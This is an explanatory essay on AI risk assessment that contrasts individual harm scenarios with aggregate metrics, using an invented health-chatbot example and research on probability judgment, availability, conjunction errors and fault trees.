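# Individual Harm Scenarios and Aggregate Metrics in AI Risk Assessment

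## What harm scenarios and aggregate metrics are, and the arithmetic that connects them

AI risk assessment means finding out how an AI system could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies do it before they release a model, regulators do it or require it, and researchers do it for systems that don't exist yet. The results take two main forms. One is an account of a particular harm, in which a certain kind of person uses the system, it responds in a certain way, and somebody is injured or defrauded. The other is a number, such as the share of test questions on which a model gave a dangerous answer, or the probability of a catastrophe within ten years. Both forms can describe the same facts and still leave a reader with opposite impressions, which raises the question of when a detailed case helps people judge a risk and when it misleads them.

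Risk analysts outside AI have long treated scenarios and numerical estimates as parts of a single description of risk. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define risk as the complete list of scenarios, each with its probability and the damage it would do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that estimates alone cannot give a comprehensive picture, and that decisions about trade-offs require estimates as well as scenarios.

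### The terms

A *harm scenario* is a specific, step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to harm, usually naming who does what and who suffers. An *individual case* is a harm that has already happened to a particular person or organisation, which proves that the harm is possible. A scenario can read exactly like a case, but it is only an argument that the harm is possible.

An *aggregate metric* is a number that summarises many cases, such as a failure rate, an expected annual loss, or a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Most of these numbers are fractions. The *denominator* is the number of uses, people or miles that the count of harms covers. Without it, "forty injuries" could mean forty among fifty users or forty among fifty million.

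The numerator also depends on what the evaluator counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared three definitions on 9,000 outputs per model. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the next added answers where the model should have refused but didn't, and the broadest added gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14% of its outputs. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore raises GPT-OSS's failure rate but barely changes Gemma's.

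A *base rate* is how often an event occurs in the relevant population, before anything is known about a particular case. *Expected harm* is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all outcomes.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of two hundred events a 10% chance, about twenty should happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because one event happening after a 10% forecast is very little evidence either way.

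Calibration also depends on what a probability is. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. They connect the two by imagining a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Both kinds of number appear in AI risk, often in the same document. A tester can measure how often a chatbot answers a certain question wrongly, but the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is a degree of confidence, because there are no past cases to count.

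### A worked example

The following chatbot and all its figures are invented. It gives health advice and has 100 million users a week.

| Step | Share of those at the previous step | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | | 100,000,000 |
| Ask about a drug dose | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| Receive a wrong dose | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Act on it | 2% | 100 |
| Suffer a serious injury | 1% | 1 |

Multiplying down the column gives one serious injury a week, or one per 100 million user-weeks, a rate most people would call negligible.

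One of the people in the bottom row might be a 71-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner. She asks the chatbot how to make up for missed tablets, and it gives her twice the right dose. She follows the advice for several days, and her daughter finds her on the bathroom floor, bleeding internally. Most people would find this alarming, and many would want the chatbot switched off. But the account doesn't show how often such injuries happen, and it would be the same whether they happened once in ten years or forty times a day.

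The rate also has a weakness, because how large the harm looks depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The same one injury a week can be reported as 1 in a million people who ask about a dose, 1 in 5,000 who receive a wrong one, 1 in 100 who act on a wrong one, or 52 injuries a year. A company that wants to reassure people will divide by all its users, while a critic will quote the annual count.

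The multiplication is valid only if each share comes from people who have reached the step before. The 2% who act must be 2% of those who received a wrong dose, who may be more trusting, or more ill, than the average user. Errors in the shares multiply as well. If each of the four could be off by a factor of two, and all four happen to err in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from sixteen injuries a week to one every sixteen weeks. (Formal risk models carry out this kind of calculation on much larger scenarios.)

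The chatbot's rate of one a week is also an average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and gets an average of one harmful output a day. If such events are independent, about 37% of days will have none and about 26% will have two or more. The same percentages apply to the chatbot's weeks, so a week without an incident does not show that the problem has been fixed.

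Averages hide a more serious difference when outcomes vary in size. Suppose a second invented fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of injuring 1,000 people at once. Its expected harm is also one injury a week, but most people who spent decades working in a health ministry would either never see it happen or find it the worst event of their careers. Kaplan and Garrick object to the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. Expected harm is the mean of that curve, so it is useful for comparing many small harms but a poor guide to a few enormous ones.

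### Why detail lowers probability

Each detail in the story of the 71-year-old reduces the number of events that match it. Suppose the chatbot's wrong doses cause one serious injury a week. If a quarter of these injuries involve blood thinners, two in five of those happen to women over seventy, and half of these women asked their question in the evening, then an injury matching the whole story happens once every twenty weeks on average.

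This is the conjunction rule. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A): the probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability that one of them is, because every instance of the pair is also an instance of the one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call it perhaps the simplest qualitative law of probability, and it holds whether or not the two things are connected. They give the case of a lawyer who fills in guesses about motive or method. The guesses may make the story more coherent, but "such additions can only lower probability". Long chains lose probability quickly. A scenario of eight steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 17% chance of running to the end. (Untrained and expert judges alike often get this wrong, which is a matter for the experiments on probability judgment.)

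The rule is easy to confuse with the separate, correct idea that learning a detail is true can raise the probability of harm. A doctor who learns that a patient takes a blood thinner should worry more about a wrong dose, because injury is more likely among people on blood thinners than among people in general. This is a conditional probability, the chance of injury given the drug. The chance that a person both takes the drug and is injured is still smaller than the chance that a person is injured. When analysts add a cause to a scenario, they learn nothing about the world and only narrow the set of events the scenario covers.

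### Why one scenario is never the total

The chatbot can also hurt people in ways other than giving wrong doses. It might tell someone with stroke symptoms to rest until morning, which could cause, say, two serious injuries a week, or miss a dangerous combination of drugs, which could cause another every two weeks. Adding the one injury a week from wrong doses brings the total to 3.5 a week, so even a well-told dosing scenario covers less than a third of the injuries.

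Scenario probabilities can be added if the scenarios don't overlap. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it can happen, so Kaplan and Garrick ask that no event appear in more than one category. A list that includes both "wrong doses given to people over seventy" and "wrong doses of blood thinners" double-counts wrong doses of blood thinners given to people over seventy. When scenarios overlap, the sum is only an upper limit on the risk from the listed scenarios.

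It leaves out the scenarios that nobody has listed, so it is not an upper limit on the risk as a whole. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this problem in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The critics argued that the possible accidents are infinite, any list is finite, and the accidents to fear are the ones left out. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete but rejected the conclusion that the reactors should not be built, because the list for any alternative is incomplete too. They proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability, as with any listed scenario. One piece of evidence about this category is always available, which is that its events have not happened yet. If they had, they would be on the list.

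This at least replaces a rhetorical question with a quantity that people can debate, though the quantity may be hard to estimate well for a new technology. A record without surprises is strong evidence after thousands of reactor-years, but much weaker evidence for a recently released model.

So a detailed scenario can lead people to overestimate the risk if they mistake how plausible it sounds for how probable it is. It can also lead them to underestimate the risk if they treat the probability of that one scenario as the total risk.

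### What one found case proves

Suppose now that a journalist finds the woman in hospital and confirms that the chatbot gave her the dose. This shows that the rate of such injuries is above zero, but estimating how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose also requires knowing how many answers were checked. If testers find one wrong dose in 200 answers, that fits the original 0.5%. The wrong answer could be word for word the same if they find only one in 10,000, but their best estimate would then be an error rate fifty times lower.

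Cases that come to light on their own rarely come with a denominator, and they are not a fair sample. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so the events in them may be those that drew the most attention, not the most probable or the most severe.

Drug regulators have faced this problem for longer. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of how specialists handle such reports, notes that official guidance advises against turning the reporting rate into a frequency. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, an investigator should also calculate how probable it is that the observed number of cases would arise by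 chance, given the illness's base rate and how many people took the drug. The investigator may then repeat the calculation with up to ten times as many cases, to allow for unreported ones. The same checks apply to the chatbot, because people also misread labels and double their tablets without using one. If two in every million people who have a question about a dose would injure themselves in a given week regardless, the chatbot's one injury brings the total to three, and a hospital that sees all three patients cannot tell from the patients alone which injury the chatbot caused.

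*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates exactly how much one failure should change a tester's mind, which depends on the rates being compared. (A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its faults.) In a test of 520 prompts, the two hypotheses might be that the model does harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A single harmful output is 1.54 times as probable under the worse hypothesis as under the better one, so it is weak evidence for the worse one. A result with no harmful output is 0.77 times as probable, which is even weaker evidence for the better one.

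At higher failure rates, a single failure can be evidence for the safer hypothesis. If a model fails on either 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200, one failure in 520 prompts favors the lower rate by about seven to one, because a model with the higher rate should have failed about five times. If the report left out the number of prompts, the same failure would look like bad news.

If testers can reproduce a failure, they have shown that the model can produce that output. No number of clean results could have ruled that out. This hardly matters for a wrong dose, because every doctor and every chatbot can give one. But when an output would do enormous damage the first time somebody used it, whether the model can produce it may be most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

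### What zero failures prove

After the newspaper story, the company repairs the chatbot. Its testers then ask the new version 10,000 questions about doses and find no wrong answers. This result does not prove that the problem is gone.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so even a faulty system will sometimes pass. Statisticians usually rule out failure rates that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3 in n. The approximation is good above about thirty trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations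 with no deaths, or even no complications.

The limit for the repaired chatbot is 3 in 10,000. A million people a week ask about doses, so the clean test is compatible with up to 300 wrong doses a week. If the later steps have not changed, 300 wrong doses a week would cause about three serious injuries a year, down from 52. The test is good evidence of a large improvement, but not evidence that wrong doses have stopped. To bring the limit down to ten wrong doses a week, the testers would need to ask 300,000 questions and find no failures.

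The testers must also sample from the right population. If they had sampled 10,000 ordinary users, only about 100 would have asked about a dose, and even the unrepaired chatbot would have had a 61% chance of passing with no wrong doses.

People easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, uses the example of a hundred laboratory animals that receive a small dose of a chemical and stay healthy. The experiment rules out an illness rate as high as 1 in 10, but a hundred animals are too few to show how far below that the true rate is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the limit as the rate in later calculations can backfire, though it may seem prudent, and recommends combining the clean result with everything else that is known: "It is better to be candid than conservative". The company's engineers, for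 instance, know what caused the old errors and whether they removed the cause.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the testers would recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of every report of zero harms how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Language models call for particular caution. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they took 10,000 answers to each. Innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

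The harder problem is the difference in scale between testing and deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful behaviour, the chance of seeing that behaviour at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which approaches 1 as n grows, even when each pᵢ is very small.

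A test can provide more information than a count of failures. Jones and colleagues measured how close each query came to producing the bad output and extrapolated from the worst ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were accurate to within a factor of ten. Angell and colleagues built deliberately unsafe versions of a model, sampled from those, and corrected for the difference to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Both methods avoid the limit set by the rule of three by adding assumptions. The forecasts, for example, require test queries from the same source as the real ones, and enough of them to reveal the pattern among the worst. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for deciding whether to expect 30 injuries or 300.

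### Four jobs of a risk judgment

The woman's story can help or hinder people in judging the chatbot, depending on which of four judgments they are making: noticing that a risk exists, estimating its probability, understanding how severe it is and who bears it, and setting priorities among risks. People can make one of these judgments well and another badly.

The division roughly follows the stages of formal risk management described by Ziosi and colleagues. Identification means finding the sources of risk and the events they could lead to, analysis means determining likelihood and consequences, and evaluation means deciding whether a risk is acceptable or needs action. Analysis covers two of the four jobs, which are worth keeping separate because a story may serve one well and the other not at all.

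The story might greatly help testers notice risks. Perhaps none of them had thought to ask about missed tablets, and now all of them will. Tversky and Kahneman strongly criticized scenarios as a tool for estimating probability, but still thought them useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible. The story also helps readers judge severity, since "serious injury" in a table could mean almost anything, and readers can't tell from the table that the injured may be mostly old, ill and on several drugs at once. But it can't be used to estimate how likely the harm is, beyond showing that the probability is more than zero.

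Priorities depend on the other three and on facts that neither the story nor the rate includes, such as the cost of a repair and the number of people the chatbot helps. A health ministry that has read only about the woman might put dosing errors first, even though missed strokes injure twice as many people in the invented figures above. A ministry that has read only "1 in 100 million" might do nothing about dosing errors or missed strokes.

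Research on stories and statistics covers these jobs unevenly. Experiments in which people imagine an event and then estimate its likelihood concern the second job. Experiments in which people read about a victim and then decide how much to give mostly concern the fourth, and a change in donations doesn't prove that anyone's estimate of the risk has changed. A result for one job is not evidence about the others, so anyone who claims that vivid cases "improve" or "distort" judgment has to say which job they mean.

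## Experiments on whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely

Few readers will do the arithmetic needed to work out how probable a harm scenario is. Most form an impression instead. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied what such impressions depend on. In a typical experiment, one group imagines an event or reads about it in detail, another group doesn't, and both estimate how likely it is. The results are less uniform than popular accounts suggest. Some famous effects have shrunk or vanished in larger studies, and other experiments suggest that people who lack a scenario can underestimate a risk.

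### Judging by what comes to mind

The *availability heuristic* means judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, give the example of estimating the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. This is often sensible, since common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones. People are also good at estimating how much they could bring to mind. In one experiment, half the participants took seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes, and the other half made the words. Across sixteen sets of letters, the average guess correlated 0.96 with the average number of words made.

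The heuristic fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to find. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words by their first letter. For most of the letters, 105 people chose the first position. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third.

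Some events, such as a war or a particular couple's divorce, have no frequency to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely these are by trying to construct a story that leads to the event. The event seems likely if a compelling story comes to mind and nearly impossible if none does. They also expected one compelling story to make others harder to think of, especially those with a different ending. They were speculating and ran no new experiment to test these ideas, but the ideas bear more directly on harm scenarios than their work on letters does.

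Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the letter task with 3,088 people in Many Labs 3, a project that ran ten psychology experiments at about twenty sites. The bias nearly disappeared under the original scoring, with 52% of people choosing the first position for most of the five letters, down from 69% in 1973. Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, fell from 0.82 to 0.09. People favored the first position for K and L, but they favored the third for N and had no clear preference for R and V.

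A second scoring, based on people's estimates of how much more common one position was, gave a d of 0.50. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, quotes only this larger figure and records the replication as successful. But Ebersole and colleagues describe this scoring inconsistently. They say that people estimated how often a letter comes first for every ten times it comes third, and that negative scores favor the first position. In the published formula, though, an answer of five, which favors the *third* position, gives a score of minus one, so either the description of the question or the stated meaning of the sign must be wrong. The simple count is safer, and it shows a real but very small bias.

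### Ease or content

The letter task also doesn't show whether people favor the first position because they feel that words beginning with R come easily or because they think of more such words. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking for more examples than people could comfortably supply. Forty women at a German university described either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then rated themselves on ten-point scales.

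Women who described six occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive, on average, than women who described twelve (6.3 versus 5.2). Among those who described unassertive behavior, the average was 5.2 after six examples and 6.2 after twelve. Both differences are the opposite of what we would expect if the number of examples mattered most. The women had apparently concluded that behavior so hard to remember couldn't be typical of them. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment, with 158 students, found smaller differences that were significant.

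If this also holds for risk, a safety team that struggled to list twelve ways a model could hurt someone might be less worried than a team that easily listed six.

*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) combined 263 studies and found that the effect was medium-sized on average. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of it, possibly because people who have to produce many examples also think of more counterexamples. Weingarten and Hutchinson also found publication bias (successful studies are more likely to be published than failures), and thought that correcting for it could reduce the estimated effect by up to a third.

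That correction may be far too small. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, found that the effect falls to about zero when large studies count for more than small ones. Seven data points, each from fewer than ten people, strongly influenced the original estimate. The blogger also collected 128 published tests, 83% of which were statistically significant. A statistical model of those results suggested that only about 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran.

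Direct repetitions of the assertiveness experiment support the same conclusion. According to Replication Index, Yeager and colleagues failed to reproduce it in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (Groncki and colleagues, 2021) reports another failure, with 661 people. In three of its four studies, the longer task felt harder, but people's ratings of their own confidence or assertiveness stayed the same. So there is little reason to think that a feeling of ease alone changes judgments of risk very much. A scenario's content could still change a judgment by raising a possibility people had not considered.

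### Imagined elections, arrests and illnesses

Experiments on imagination are closer to what happens when somebody reads a harm scenario. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference, so picturing the outcome seems to have been enough.

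In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in how many wins and losses they predicted. Neither experiment included a group that imagined nothing, so the results can't show which group's forecasts changed or whose were better.

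Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, had people imagine events happening to them. People who imagined being arrested for a crime later thought this more likely to happen to them than did people who had not imagined it. In the best-known of the four experiments, researchers went door to door to talk about cable television, which was then new. Some householders heard about its advantages, while others imagined themselves enjoying it. When the cable company later offered subscriptions, about 47% of those who had imagined using the service signed up, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about its advantages.

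That is a large difference, but subscribing is a decision, not a probability estimate. Someone can find a service more attractive without judging any event more likely. The arrest experiment is therefore better evidence about risk, although the cable experiment is better known.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy, while others were given ones that were hard to picture, including an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who tried to imagine the easy ones thought they were more likely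 to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to. If this holds for AI, imagining a chatbot giving a wrong dose might make that event seem more likely, while imagining many systems slowly degrading a financial market might make that seem less likely.

None of these three papers appears to have had a large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data. Gregory and colleagues found the effect with more than one event, which is somewhat reassuring. But these were small studies from the same period as the letter task and the assertiveness experiment, whose results held up poorly when researchers repeated them with hundreds or thousands of people. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

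### Adding a detail

The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts. Adding a detail to a forecast changes which event is being judged, and by the conjunction rule the more detailed event can't be more probable than the original. Someone who imagines an election result, by contrast, is still judging the same result.

In a test reported in their 1983 paper on the fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 professional forecasters at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The combination is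 a special case of the suspension, yet it received more than three times the probability. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so an invasion was easy to imagine, and it provided a reason for the break in relations.

Each forecaster saw only one of these two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The two averages can't both be right, but we can't tell from the experiment which is wrong. The story about Poland may have inflated the estimate, or the forecasters who saw the question without the story may not have thought of any way it could happen, making 0.14% too low. Neither event happened in 1983, which fits both figures about equally well.

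The most famous demonstration in the paper concerns Linda, an invented woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Many laboratories have reproduced this result.

Researchers have disagreed about what the conjunction fallacy means. Some critics argued that people reason better about counts than about the probability of a single case. In *The Dependence of the Conjunction Fallacy on Subtle Linguistic Factors*, Fiedler (1988) asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and feminists. The share of people who committed the fallacy fell from 91% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman had already found a similar drop, from 65% to 25%, when they replaced percentages with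 counts in a question about heart attacks.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) tested whether people still commit the conjunction fallacy when they estimate counts instead of probabilities, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Hertwig expected counts to remove the fallacy and Kahneman did not. To try to resolve this, they agreed on the tests beforehand, with Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig also suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning everyone in either group. Counts alone didn't remove the fallacy. It disappeared when the researchers also made the wording clearer and removed the unrelated items around the important ones. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the findings differently.

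This is a good reason for someone assessing a chatbot to ask for counts where possible. If the question is how many of a million users will be injured, it is fairly obvious that the injured women over seventy are among the injured. Counts help less with a unique event, such as the first theft of a particular company's most advanced model, because the assessor has to imagine the hundred or thousand cases before counting them.

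### Support theory and unpacking

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a formal account of why the description of an event affects its judged probability. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions and not to the events themselves. A description A has a certain amount of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

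P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Now suppose that A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂. "A" and "A₁ or A₂" are the same event, but naming the parts may remind people of evidence they would otherwise have missed. The theory therefore assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Splitting an event into named sub-events in this way is called *unpacking*, and it tends to raise the event's total judged probability.

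In an invented example, a hospital manager estimates the probability that a chatbot will injure a patient this year. Her support for "it will" is 2 and her support for "it won't" is 8, so her estimate is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. A colleague then asks her about wrong doses, missed strokes and dangerous combinations of drugs. These have support of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, or 4 altogether, so her estimate rises to 4/(4 + 8), or 33%, even though she hasn't learned anything new about the chatbot.

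The colleague could also have unpacked "it won't" by reminding the manager that pharmacists catch some errors, patients ignore some advice, and the chatbot may be right nearly all the time. If these reminders raise the support for "it won't" from 8 to 12, the manager's estimate falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 25%. An assessor who lists every way a system could do harm, but no way the harm could fail to happen, has unpacked only one of the two possibilities.

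People's estimates move in the direction the theory predicts. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes when they saw only that category. When they saw heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately.

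Natural causes accounted for about 92% of deaths, and unnatural causes for about 8%. Unpacking moved the estimate for natural causes, which was too low, closer to the truth, but it moved the estimate for unnatural causes, which was already four times too high, further away. Whether a list of scenarios improves a risk estimate similarly depends on whether the estimate was too low or too high to begin with, which an assessor often doesn't know.

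Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that unpacking can also lower an estimate when the named examples are atypical. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" than to death from disease, although both descriptions cover the same deaths. The atypical examples seem to have drawn their attention away from more typical ones, such as heart disease. This result contradicts the inequality above, so a far-fetched AI scenario at the top of a list could make the whole category seem less likely.

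### What people miss when nobody names it

A person who imagines too few scenarios, or none, can make the opposite error. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this error with a diagram that branches from a failure, in this case a car that won't start, into its possible causes. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. With the full tree, they put about 8 in "all other problems".

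Other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The missing causes could still occur, so their share should have moved to "all other problems".

| Branches missing from the tree | "All other problems" should have received | It actually received |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47 | 14 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61 | 23 |

(Figures are per 100 failures. The middle column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree.)

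The second group saw a list of reasons a car might not start, with the battery left out, and most of them hardly noticed the omission. Experienced mechanics also made too little allowance for what was missing.

Part of the shortfall may have arisen because people fitted missing causes into the remaining branches. Hirt and Castellan (1988) argued in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* that the branches were vague enough to allow this. For instance, someone who can't find "battery" on the list might count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. That would make people look more forgetful than they were, but the total for "all other problems" would still be a poor guide to how much the tree had left out.

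The fault-tree results suggest that when a list of AI risks ends in "other", as Kaplan and Garrick advised, people will give that category far too small a probability, particularly if the list looks complete. A scenario can correct this by naming a missing branch, but it can also overcorrect. In the same series of experiments, people gave a branch more weight when Fischhoff and colleagues presented it as two branches, an effect that support theory later described.

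Tversky and Kahneman quote an example of the same failure outside the laboratory. The geographer Robert Kates found that people who managed land on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what could happen. A scenario about a larger flood might have raised their estimates, and in this case the higher estimates could well have been more accurate.

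### Which AI failures people notice

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, looked for similar gaps in what people know about AI. The Carnegie Mellon University team surveyed 960 Americans in August and September 2025. They wrote 24 short scenarios, two for each of twelve kinds of failure, many based on reported incidents. Most involve a fictional chatbot named Waso. In one, a user whose dog has diarrhea asks Waso for help, and it recommends euthanasia and lists nearby clinics. Each participant saw one scenario. Half saw only the situation, such as the sick dog, and had to think of something that could go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong.

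Participants who had to think of a failure themselves mostly thought of bad answers. About 27% of their responses mentioned false information the AI had made up, and about 28% mentioned other poor output. They rarely mentioned malicious use or the way developers collect and use data, although both are common in incident reports. They also seldom thought of companies being unclear about what a system can't do, or of people using it in ways its developers hadn't foreseen.

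Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they encounter themselves. Consistent with this, people who didn't use AI mentioned problems with data more often than users did. But the scenarios may also help explain why malicious uses were missing, since most scenarios asked participants to imagine being the user, and people don't readily imagine themselves as criminals.

The scenarios did widen the range of harms that people considered. When the survey asked about AI's impact in general, people mostly named job losses, damage to the environment and a decline in creativity or critical thinking. With a particular situation in mind, they also thought of injuries, financial losses and legal trouble, usually even without reading about the failure. In a scenario about a property dispute, 14 of the roughly 20 people who saw only the situation mentioned legal consequences, as did 17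 of those who also read that Waso had cited a nonexistent law.

The survey can't show whether reading about a failure made it seem more likely, because the two groups rated different events. People who saw only the situation rated the failure they had just thought of, while the others rated the one in the scenario. Both groups mostly chose "likely". The questions about consequences also differed, because only the first group was told to assume that the failure had already happened.

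High ratings aren't evidence of the conjunction fallacy here either, because participants rated how likely "this hypothetical scenario or something similar" was, which includes far more than one dog getting sick. Everyone who saw a scenario in which students used Waso to write their essays rated it very likely, and that rating was surely correct.

Li and colleagues compare their results with an earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, in which people thought most risks from chatbots were unlikely. They conjecture that the stories caused the difference. That's possible, but the two surveys also asked different people different questions about different risks. The Carnegie Mellon participants also knew the technology unusually well; 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. A direct test would ask similar groups to rate the same failure, with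 and without a story about it.

People thought most readily of bad answers, but they rated human misuses, such as the essays, as the most likely failures. This result fits poorly with the idea that people judge likelihood by what comes to mind. Li and colleagues think that news coverage may have made the misuses seem likely and that the design of their scenarios may explain part of the mismatch.

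### Trained risk assessors

Most people in these experiments were students or members of the public who answered once, within minutes, and had no stake in being right. A trained assessor may have weeks, colleagues who disagree, and records of earlier failures. It would be convenient if training removed the errors, but the forecasters in Istanbul and the car mechanics are evidence against that. So are doctors. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a patient with abdominal pain to physicians at Stanford. When the list of diagnoses named only two, the physicians gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. When the list named more of the alternatives, the same set of possibilities received 69%. (Political experts also inflate their probabilities when they work through detailed scenarios.)

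Still, these professionals were filling in questionnaires, which is not how they normally work. The forecasters in Istanbul couldn't compare the two questions about Soviet relations, whereas an assessor with a table of scenarios can see that one row is a special case of another. The physicians couldn't examine the patient or order a test. Experiments of this kind show that a question's wording can affect even experts' answers, but they can't show how much of the error would remain if assessors looked up base rates, checked that their probabilities add up and challenged each other's estimates.

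Most of these experiments can't measure calibration. Questions about how common certain letters or causes of death are have correct answers, but for a diplomatic crisis or an arrest, the researchers could only show that two groups gave different estimates. The Carnegie Mellon survey recruited eight specialists in responsible AI, seven of them graduate students, but they checked which kind of failure each scenario illustrated and gave no probabilities. To test whether scenarios help trained assessors, researchers would need to give similar teams the same AI system, some with scenarios and some without, and score their forecasts against the harms that followed.

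## Experiments on identified victims and statistical victims

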